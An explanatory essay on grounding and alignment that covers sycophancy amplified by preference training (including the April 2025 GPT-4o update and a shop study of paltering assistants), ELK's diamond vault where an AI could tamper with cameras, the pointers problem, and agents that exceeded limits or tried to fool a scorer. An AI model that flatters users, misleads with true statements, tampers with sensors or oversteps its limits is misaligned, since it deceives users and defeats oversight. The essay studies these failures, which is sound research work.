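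Su and Cardie found that models asked for clarification even less when they were given Wikipedia passages along with the question. A folder full of dated files may have a similar effect on an agent, because the agent can act on one reading of "old" without seeing any sign that there is another.

### Shared context as a form of alignment

The philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, count failures like these as misalignment. They argue that work on alignment has concentrated on ethics and neglected the norms by which people hold a conversation. Their CONTEXT-ALIGN framework sets out eleven things a conversational system should do:

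- interpret words such as "here", "it" and "tall" as the context requires
- keep track of what both sides take for granted, separately for each conversation
- keep track of the moves made so far, such as requests and promises
- follow the topic and the question under discussion
- take in corrections without making the user start again
- infer what people imply as well as what they literally say
- keep ethical rules from needlessly getting in the way of communication
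- work out the intended audience and its norms when several contexts run together
- point out misunderstandings and ask the user to resolve ambiguities
- let users inspect and correct its picture of the context
- remember relevant things from earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy

Sterken and Kirkpatrick think current designs limit how far models can meet these standards. A model can process only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the early parts drop out, and the model may no longer have the information to work out what a word like "it" refers to. Larger windows and external memory keep more of the conversation, but then the model may mix up unrelated parts of it. For example, it might answer a question about a bill with advice about a software fault that the user mentioned earlier. Sterken and Kirkpatrick call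 this mixing context collapse, a term from research on social media, where a person's friends, family and employer may all read the same post.

The way people use and train models also limits them. Users have to describe the situation in a prompt, whereas two people talking would work it out together. Training and standing instructions give a model much the same manner in every setting, while a professor can joke with colleagues at dinner and then give a formal lecture.

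These are arguments rather than measurements, and some are stronger than others. The trade-off between forgetting and mixing things up is real, but people face it too, and better selection of what to recall can ease it. The complaint about prompts is weaker, because a model calculates its reply from the whole conversation within its window. A correction in the user's third message can therefore change how the model interprets the first. Sterken and Kirkpatrick also claim that nobody can persuade a model to adopt a sarcastic tone without a jailbreak, but current assistants readily do so on request. They are inclined to think the limits are insurmountable in principle, but concede that this might be wrong. Some of their suggestions, such as having a model confirm its reading of a request, need no new architecture.

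### Is a misreading a wrong aim?

Under Christiano's definition, the agent that deleted the contracts may be fully aligned, like the assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. It may have been trying to do what the owner wanted and been wrong only about what she meant by "old", which is a fact about the world.

Misreading what a user wants is different from having a wrong aim, because the two respond differently to information. If the owner had added "but keep the contracts", an agent that was trying to serve her would have kept them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already had a clear statement of their limits and went beyond them. People who work on alignment still have good reason to study misreadings, because alignment is measured against what the user wants. An agent with a false belief about paracetamol can still be right about what the nurse wants, but one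 with a false belief about what the owner wants will work against her however hard it tries to help, and nobody could tell from its deletions alone whether it cared.

The misreading itself is therefore best classified as a failure of grounding, but the decision to act on it without asking needs a separate explanation. The agent may not have detected that "old" had a second meaning, which would again be a failure of grounding. Or it may have detected the ambiguity and gone ahead because its training rewarded finished tasks but not questions. In that case, it prioritized finishing the task over doing what the owner wanted, which is also a failure of alignment.

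Sometimes there is no fact about what the user meant for the agent to get wrong. Suppose the folder also contains a drawing that the firm has replaced but that the city still holds as the approved plan. The owner has never thought about this drawing, so her instruction neither includes nor excludes it. If the agent asked her about it, she would form an intention rather than report one she already had. If the agent deletes the drawing without asking, it treats the deletion as agreed when the two of them never settled it. This is a failure of conversational grounding, even though the agent has no false belief about which files she had in mind.

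### Repairing the agent that deleted the wrong files

A developer can find out which explanation applies by giving fresh copies of the agent the same instruction and a copy of the folder.

| What the developer finds | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Asked what "old files" could mean, the agent gives only the reading based on dates | It doesn't detect the ambiguity | Supply project notes and earlier requests, and train it on ambiguous instructions |
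| It lists both readings but deletes without asking, and keeps the contracts once told to | It detects the ambiguity but doesn't act on it | Reward questions that prevent costly mistakes, or have the harness require confirmation |
| It deletes the contracts even after the owner says to keep them | Its aim is wrong | Change what training rewards, and restrict what the agent can delete |

More information about what the owner wants would help in the first case but not in the last, where the agent already has it and ignores it.

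An agent that always asked would be tiresome, so it also has to judge when a question is worthwhile. In their lecture slides, Jokinen and Traum (2026), in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, describe a trade-off between maximising mutual understanding and minimising the cost of reaching it. In a simple version, an agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c,

where p is the probability that its reading is right, L is the loss if it acts on a wrong reading, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose the agent is 90 percent confident, replacing the contracts would take ten hours, and answering a question would take the owner one minute. Acting at once has an expected cost of 0.1 × 600, or 60 minutes, so the agent should ask. If she had only wanted a list of the old files, a wrong reading might waste two minutes. The expected cost would be 12 seconds, and the agent should simply produce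 the list.

Making actions reversible also helps, by the same calculation. If the harness moves files to a folder the owner can restore them from in five minutes, the expected time lost to a wrong reading falls to half a minute, which is less than asking her would take. The agent's aims and its understanding of her are unchanged, but its mistake does much less damage.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is reliable. An agent that is wrongly 99.9 percent sure that "old" refers to dates would calculate an expected loss of 36 seconds and delete the contracts without asking. For permanent deletions, it is safer to always require the agent to show the owner what it will delete, because this check doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. It gives her the evidence of understanding that Clark and Brennan describe while she can still repair the mistake. The presentation also matters, because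 she might approve a bare list of 212 file names without reading it but would probably stop at the line "includes 14 signed contracts".

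## How alignment training changes accuracy

A developer might fix the agent that deleted the contracts by rewarding it for asking first. That training could also raise or lower the accuracy of its factual answers. If such side effects are common, grounding and alignment are independent problems that can't be fixed separately.

The most studied side effect is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. If a user mentions that she thinks antibiotics cure colds, a sycophantic model may agree, even though it would have answered correctly if she had not given her opinion.

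### From raters' approval to a model's agreement

Preference training can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A reward model fitted to such choices gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

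Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how reinforcement learning can then turn a small bias into a large one. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the optimisation. A larger β lets the model move further from the version it started as.

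Suppose a user writes "I think antibiotics cure colds. Is that right?" and the model can only agree or correct her (the figures here are invented). Before preference training, it corrects her 80 percent of the time and agrees 20 percent of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons, so the reward model assigns it a reward of 1.4 and the correction 1.0. At β = 5, the difference of 0.4 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4. This raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.85, which is a probability of 65 percent. The last column shows the result if raters prefer the correction instead and the two rewards are swapped.

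| Strength of optimisation (β) | Model agrees, if raters favour agreement 60 to 40 | Model agrees, if raters favour the correction 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 93% | 0.5% |

The raters were almost evenly divided, but strong optimisation makes the model agree almost always. In the last column, the same procedure almost eliminates the error.

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before optimisation. If it had agreed only once in 1,000 attempts, optimisation at β = 5 would have raised the rate to less than 1 percent, so it is hard to make a model abandon a fact it is already sure of. Strong optimisation can favour agreement when a few agreeing answers have very high scores, even if corrections score better on average.

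Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's false belief. They added a false belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the others.

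This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the measured bias predicted the direction of the change. The researchers put a false belief in every prompt, so the 30 to 40 percent figure isn't an estimate for everyday conversation.

The reason raters favour agreement is less certain. Some may like an answer that sounds supportive even if they know it is wrong, while others may share the user's mistake. Better information would help the raters who think antibiotics cure colds, but not those who were being kind. Shapira and colleagues suspect that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

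### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

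The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons.

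OpenAI's tests failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but measuring whether users like a model can't reveal that it has become sycophantic. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

OpenAI gave no figures for factual accuracy, so the episode directly shows only that training had shifted the model towards pleasing people. When researchers control the facts, they can more easily study whether such a shift also produces false statements.

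### A shop assistant trained to please

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) created such a setting with a simulated shop. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In the shop, a customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while an AI assistant has a table of the products' features. The researchers varied what the table contained about the cheapest product and compared small Llama models before and after preference training that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

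| What the assistant's table showed about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Customers were pleased, and more than 80 percent of the trained model's answers got the top rating.

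To check whether the assistant could still tell which products had the feature, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability of its answer as its internal belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the size of the correlation between what a model believes and what it claims. The index is 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs. It is 0 when a model always states what it believes or always states the opposite, because its claims depend on its beliefs in both cases. Training raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

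If so, the training damaged honesty more than grounding. This conclusion, like a MASK result, assumes that the model's answers to separate questions reflect its beliefs.

Liang and colleagues also found that some of the harm involved paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A test that counted only false statements would miss it. Before training, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on their measure of how well the customer's purchase turned out. After training, the loss was 0.89, the largest for any of the four kinds of misleading language they studied.

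The effects were much weaker outside the shop. Paltering became 57.8 percent more frequent in the shop but only 7.9 percent more frequent across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants. The shop was also designed so that a lie would please the customer, who rated the answer before finding out what the product was like. In *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, raters judged answers after seeing simulated consequences, and the resulting models served users' goals better.

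### Does a warmer style cost accuracy?

Training can reduce accuracy even when nobody rewards agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used no preference training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing the content, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

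The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and by 4.9 points on general knowledge. The average increase across models and tests was 7.43 points, although the paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 when they said they were sad. Most of the models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would have given little warning of the added errors.

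Further training can damage a model whatever the style of the training text. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm style caused the warm models' higher error rates.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on the replies in their original tone as well as on warm versions. They also built a smaller training set with tasks like those in the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In another, the tone depended on the subject, so a mathematics question got a direct answer and a person in distress got a kind one. The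 table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and honesty on the MASK benchmark.

| | Before | General conversations, original tone | General conversations, warm | Matched tasks, warm | Matched tasks, tone by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: Llama 3.1 | 74% | 65% | 65% | 74% | 71% |
| Accuracy: Qwen3 | 82% | 73% | 76% | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy: DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
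| Honesty: Llama 3.1 | 50% | 34% | 42% | 27% | 42% |
| Honesty: Qwen3 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 22% | 51% |
| Honesty: DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 42% | 57% | 55% | 62% |

The general conversations reduced accuracy at least as much in their original tone as in the warm one, and warm training on matched tasks hardly reduced it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between training data and tests does the damage. That fits their accuracy figures but not their honesty figures. On matched tasks, uniformly warm training lowered the honesty of all three models, and varying the tone gave a better result each time. (The honesty test had only 125 examples, and Qwen3's jump to 63 percent shows how erratic it can be.)

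The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The cold-style comparison used larger models and far fewer conversations, so the data may have harmed only Shi and colleagues' models. Neither study rules out a warm model that is accurate. The honesty scores suggest that a warm model may be capable of answering correctly but less likely to do so.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Current models are still sycophantic, some much more than others. *FIGS* (2026) tests them in multi-turn conversations and is designed not to count ordinary kindness as sycophancy. It also compares the usual instructions with a prompt that tells a model to hold its position under pressure while acknowledging what the user has disclosed.

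| Model | Sycophantic, usual instructions | Sycophantic, improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

A strictly factual prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed to give appropriate acknowledgement in 8 to 42 percent of cases, which almost never happened with the improved prompt. As with steering, the improvement came without any new facts.

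Instructions can also raise or lower accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares several personas on TruthfulQA questions in which the user keeps challenging the answer. An objective persona finished with 81.9 percent of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6 percent and a strongly sycophantic one with 8.7 percent. A single accuracy score for a model can therefore be misleading without a description of how the user behaved.

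### Confidence and variety after training

Sycophancy depends on what the user believes, but preference training can also distort a model's confidence when the user has expressed no opinion. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual success rate on part of a multiple-choice test grew from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. According to the report, the same post-training produced large gains on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating popular myths.

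In the University of Chicago doctoral thesis *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) argues more broadly that current training produces fluency, safety and a consistent tone but hides a lack of grounding, and calls for "grounded alignment" instead. Some of the evidence is that models that can take in very long texts still lose track of situations that change as the text goes on, such as the state of some boxes after a series of actions. This shows that alignment training leaves a gap in grounding, but not that it causes one.

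*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), which is also part of the thesis, measures a model's "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Four equally likely tokens would give a branching factor of 4. Alignment training typically makes the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller, and at the start of an answer it can fall from 12 to 1.2. Yang describes the result as "stylistic collapse".

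A smaller branching factor does not show that a model's answers are more accurate. The pretrained model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has a branching factor of about 1.8. If training moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the factor falls to about 1.06, whichever city gets the 0.99. But a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.99 on every such question, and is right 70 percent of the time, is badly overconfident. This kind of concentration may be part of why calibration gets worse after training.

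Yang's proposed remedies include a program that switches between a pretrained model and its aligned version token by token. This improves the combination of variety and quality in creative and conversational writing. That improvement isn't a measure of factual accuracy, and "grounded" in the thesis mostly means tied to the context and the model's own output.

### When training makes answers more accurate

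InstructGPT is the classic example of alignment training improving accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that, on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it invented information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Preference training can't account for the whole improvement, because a version trained only to imitate example answers invented information even less often.

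A clearer result comes from changing the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q along with each answer, and rewarded it with

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with full confidence scores −1, and one given with no confidence scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states q = p, and that highest value is p². A model with a 60 percent chance of being right expects 0.36 if it says so and only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. Since p² rises with p, finding better answers still pays.

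On one set of questions, a model trained with a simple reward for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37, while a model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.03 and almost the same accuracy. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, so the difference came from the reward. Shapira and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, because selecting for high reward made a model more truthful on the prompts where the reward favoured correction.

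Most of the effect on accuracy thus seems to depend on the reward, and preference training does not inherently make models less truthful. Training models to imitate warm replies or unsuitable conversations also reduced accuracy, even though no reward was involved. With either method, developers who train for good behaviour can't assume that the model will also be accurate.

Developers cannot always reward a model for telling the truth. Damani and colleagues could do so because they used questions with known answers. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ whenever a model endorses a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In the example of the cold, λ would be 0.4, which cancels the reward for agreeing and leaves the model agreeing 20 percent of the time, as it did before training. But someone first has to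 mark the belief as false, and the training software has to detect when the model agrees with it. A company whose raters and reference texts were wrong about antibiotics would penalise the model for correcting the user.

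## Whether an AI can share human goals without sharing human concepts

Someone with a cold wants to get well. Her goal concerns her body, but a model that developers train on approval may end up with information only about which answers people approve of. This suggests an argument that alignment depends on grounding:

1. People's goals concern things in the world, such as health or trees.
2. A system can pursue such a goal only if something in it stands for that thing.
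3. So a system without concepts that match ours can't have our goals.

The argument is compatible with the independence claim, which covers only particular errors in systems that are right about much else.

Most human goals concern the outside world, but some concern only the text itself. If a person asks for a poem of fourteen lines, a program can aim at fourteen lines without representing trees or bodies.

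### Goals about things nobody observes

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes such goals formally in what he calls the pointers problem. He represents a person as an agent with a causal model of the world, which is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The agent chooses the action that maximises its expected utility,

E[u(X)],

where X is the set of all the variables in the model and u is the agent's utility function. A few of the variables are observations, such as the light that reaches the agent's eyes. The rest are hidden variables, such as trees and other people's moods, which the agent has to infer. Wentworth's main point is that u depends mostly on the hidden variables. A woman wants her friend to be happy, and it isn't enough for her that he looks happy.

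The agent only needs to calculate the variables that its choices affect, so it can value the happiness of strangers it will never meet or think about. Nobody could learn from its behaviour that it values their happiness, because its choices don't affect them.

An AI that tries to increase someone else's utility function u could use that person's model of the world, but the model may be wrong. If the AI uses a better model, the variables that u depends on may not exist in it. For example, someone who wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be content has a goal that no fact about the world can satisfy. One commenter replied that people have often discovered that things they valued don't exist, and that an AI should handle such cases in the way people would endorse on reflection. This is sensible, but it means the AI must also learn what people would endorse.

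Wentworth also shows how an AI could learn the wrong variable. Suppose the AI asks people to rank possible futures based on pictures from each one. People rank a future low if the news shows mass graves, but they don't notice anything wrong if the killings stay out of the news. The AI may conclude that people mainly want to avoid hearing about massacres.

### Two models of one tree

An AI can predict everything a camera will show and still have no variable for the thing its owner cares about. Suppose a fixed camera photographs a garden once a day. The picture is green if the tree is standing and brown if it has fallen.

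One model has a hidden variable for the tree. A standing tree has a 1 percent chance of falling each day, and a fallen tree stays down. The picture is green if the tree is standing and brown if it has fallen. The other model has variables only for the pictures. After a green picture, the next has a 99 percent chance of being green, and after a brown picture, the next is always brown. The two models assign the same probability to every possible series of pictures.

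The AI can also act. Watering the tree reduces its daily chance of falling to 0.1 percent. Alternatively, the AI can permanently fix a board painted with a green tree in front of the lens. Both models can include these actions, and they still agree about the pictures:

| Plan | Green picture after 100 days (both models) | Tree standing after 100 days (only the model with a tree variable) |
|---|---|---|
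| Do nothing | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Water the tree | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Put up the board | 100% | 36.6% |

The owner wants the tree to stand, so the AI should water it. An AI that models only pictures can't calculate the last column, whether the tree stands. The closest goal it can have is a green picture, and the best way to get one is to use the board.

Now suppose that someone may take the board down later. To predict the next picture correctly, the model of pictures has to keep track of how long the board has been up. If the board comes down after 100 days, the model must give a green picture a probability of 36.6 percent, the same as the probability that the tree is standing. The harder prediction task has therefore forced information about the tree into the model, although nobody gave it a variable for trees. The match is still imperfect, because the new quantity stands for what the camera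 would show without the board, and a plastic tree could produce the same picture as a living one.

The example also helps test the claim that a system can pursue a goal only if something in it stands for what the goal is about. A sprinkler on a timer may keep the tree alive even though nothing in it stands for a tree. But it would keep watering the same ground after the tree had fallen. It serves the owner's goal without pursuing it, since pursuing the goal involves adjusting to the state of the tree. An assistant that does whatever the owner says needs less information about trees, but it needs something that stands for the owner and what she says.

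The goal requires internal states that track the tree, which is a weaker requirement than reference in the philosophers' sense. An exact copy of a trained model that came about by chance may refer to nothing, but it would look after the tree just as reliably.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI that has the information people need but may not report it. The AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the AI then looks for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must contain information about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict the video correctly.

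In their example, the person's model has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, which gives whatever is at that point. A simple procedure can translate between them by searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the person's values matches its location.

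This is a counterexample to the conclusion that a system needs concepts matching ours. The predictor has no concept of the diamond's location as people think of it, but it can calculate that location from its variables. An AI with this predictor could aim to keep the diamond in the vault. It needs enough information to distinguish the cases that our concept distinguishes, but it can store that information in an unfamiliar form. The model of pictures with the permanent board doesn't meet this condition, because the state of the tree can't be calculated from its variables.

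The translation is easy here because both models describe positions in space. *Prizes for ELK proposals* singles out severe "ontology mismatches", where the two models divide up the world very differently, as making the problem especially hard.

Even an easy translation may be hard to produce by training. Developers could add a part called a reporter, which answers questions about the vault, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" works out the answer from the predictor's information. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They differ only when the video would mislead a person:

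| | Diamond safe | Diamond stolen and camera hacked |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera shows | A diamond | A diamond |
| Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Yes | No |
| Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Yes | Yes |

If the people who supply the training answers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator makes the same mistake. The same happens when raters believe a popular myth.

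A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of cases like these and rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. A human simulator gives the same answer to both cases, so it would miss the reward. But a reporter might also earn the reward by varying its answers with a detail unrelated to the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a way to avoid translating. Developers would find out why the diamond appears on camera when no one has tampered with it, then test whether the same explanation holds in a new case. With the painted board, the picture would be green for an abnormal reason, and the test might detect this without a variable for trees. The method still requires the predictor's internal states to differ when someone has tampered with the camera. It would also flag harmless changes,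 such as a new camera, and someone would have to sort those from thefts.

### An encyclopaedia in an unknown script

Another AI safety researcher, Stuart Armstrong, imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The book is useless to us on its own, but with a short text in both Linear A and English, like the Rosetta Stone, we could translate it and learn an enormous amount. The short text can't have contained all that information, so most of it must already have been in the encyclopaedia, and we lacked only the link between its symbols and things we know about.

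Armstrong compares the encyclopaedia with a book of random marks. A key might exist that turns the marks into true statements about the world, but it would have to contain all the information itself. The encyclopaedia needs only a short key because its writers lived in the same world as we do.

Patterns in the text can even provide some of the key. Suppose we think "snark" means fur and "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. If the encyclopaedia nearly always connects "gavagai" with "snark", "gavagai" probably means a rabbit, and if it never does, a meal is more likely. Harnad's learner with a Chinese dictionary has only definitions, but someone with a whole encyclopaedia can also use what they know about the world to work out which interpretation fits. One commenter argued that nobody would need the Rosetta Stone if they had enough text.

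A model's internal states can contain a great deal of information about trees or health, but developers who want to give the model a goal in those terms first have to find out which states carry that information.

Armstrong later considered whether an AI could learn human goals from text. He had already shown that behaviour alone can't reveal the goals of someone who may be irrational. When Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, with $700,000 at stake, he obviously wanted to win. A father who beats his young daughter at chess may have been trying to lose. The moves alone don't show the difference, so an observer needs assumptions about what people usually want in each situation. Human writing is full of such assumptions, and even GPT-3 gave sensible answers about Kasparov both as Deep Blue's opponent and as the father. Armstrong concluded that language models can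 overcome this problem, but he cautioned that a model might understand the phrase "ensure human flourishing" very well as text while its concepts of "human" and "flourishing" differ from ours. It would also have to apply those words in situations where people have no agreed definition of them.

A reply on the same forum denied that this was much of a problem for capable models. People write that dogs are mammals more often than they write that dogs are reptiles, because dogs are mammals. A good enough model of human writing will therefore also be a good model of the world people write about. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the locations of cities supports this, and so does the fact that agents routinely find and edit the right files.

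The exchange then turned to systems that pursue a goal stated in words. Such a system can more easily "ensure human flourishing" if the meaning of "flourishing" can shift towards something easy to achieve. The person defending language models answered that this can happen only if the system also controls how the goal is interpreted. But a separate interpreter doesn't remove the danger, because the system could try to fool it, much as the agents in July 2026 tried to fool a scorer. An interpreter that understands "flourishing" perfectly can still approve a bad plan if it has false information about the plan's results.

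### How similar are the concepts of models and people?

The more closely a model's concepts resemble ours, the easier it should be to translate between them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones organised images more similarly to one another.

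They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The score was the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. Better language models tended to have higher scores, although they had learned from text alone.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews similar evidence from text, images, sound and brain recordings. In one study, by Du and colleagues, people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early version of Gemini judged which object in a group was the odd one out. The study used 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. Both models organised the objects much as people did, including by whether they were animals.

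Ramidi and Scharp accept that the structure is shared but deny that it shows how reality is at the most basic level. The word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and its Portuguese equivalent and pictures of dragons have similar neighbours, although dragons don't exist. They attribute the structure to the way people experience the world and then write about, photograph and draw it. They also warn that the data come from human life on Earth. Ordinary photographs, for example, leave out light that people can't see. This limits what researchers can infer about reality from the evidence, but it matters less for alignment, because an AI needs concepts that fit human experience if it is to share human goals.

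A more serious question is how detailed the agreement is. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour test with far more pictures. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours in the original set of 1,024 pictures, but only 0.8 percent in a set of 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still shared between 35 and 62 percent in the larger set, so its size alone doesn't explain the drop.

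In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of one car may be another car. In a very large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbours, agreement stayed about the same however large the collection was. The models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Agreement rose with better language models, but the rise levelled off for recent models when the team measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

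Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, seem to have found the opposite. After they corrected for the higher similarity scores that larger models can get by chance, agreement about the overall arrangement largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues point out that in a set of about a thousand items, the ten nearest neighbours make up 1 percent of the set, so apparent local agreement there is still agreement about broad categories.

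These tests compare separate vision and language models, so they provide little direct evidence about how a current model trained on both text and images compares with a person. Agreement on broad categories is probably enough for a task like fetching a sponge, but it may not be enough for a goal like human flourishing if a powerful system looks for unusual ways to satisfy its own version of the concept.

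In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's internal states may be partly or even fully "alien". Models have very different learning histories from ours and succeed by different standards, so they may track features that help with prediction without dividing up the world as we do. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously but don't claim to have measured it. The predictor in the vault shows that unfamiliar concepts can be harmless if they preserve the distinctions people care about. They are dangerous if they merge cases we need to keep apart. For example, a hospital model might have a single state for "the patient has recovered" and "the record says the patient has recovered", because the two always occurred together in training.

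### Understanding happiness without caring about it

Even a perfect match of concepts wouldn't make an AI aligned. Nate Soares describes two AIs that both seem to make people happy during training by telling jokes, buying flowers and listening to people's troubles.

One of these AIs aims at something it represents as happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. When it becomes powerful enough, it locks each person in a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other AI never aimed at happiness. Its friendly behaviour came from a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance out in training. When it becomes more powerful, the balance changes, and it spends most of its resources on those goals.

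The remedies differ too. Developers would have to correct the concept that the AI with the cells is pursuing, while the other AI would need to acquire happiness as a goal. Soares compares this second AI to the primates that invented condoms. They had never had genetic fitness as a goal, so they weren't misapplying a concept of it.

Soares thinks it is a mistake to expect the AI with the cells to improve as it learns more about people, because GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't make them happy. An AI could understand what people mean by "happiness" and still pursue a different concept that it had formed through rewards. It could use the accurate concept to answer questions about happiness while the other one guided its actions.

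A commenter on the pointers problem imagines a person and an alien who, after a long conversation, agree on what human happiness is. The alien can identify happy people as well as the person can, but it doesn't care whether anyone is happy, and explaining the word further won't change that. The commenter calls this the motivation problem and thinks it is separate from the problem of finding matching concepts.

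The way to make the alien care depends on the alien. One might obey any instruction it understood, while another might need a long series of rewards. The commenter also imagines an alien that would need brain surgery and another that would change only after thousands of years of selective breeding. Defenders of the pointers problem reply that all these methods still require someone to specify the right thing. A surgeon has to find the brain cells that stand for happiness, and a trainer has to reward happiness itself, because rewarding smiles might produce an alien that cares about smiles.

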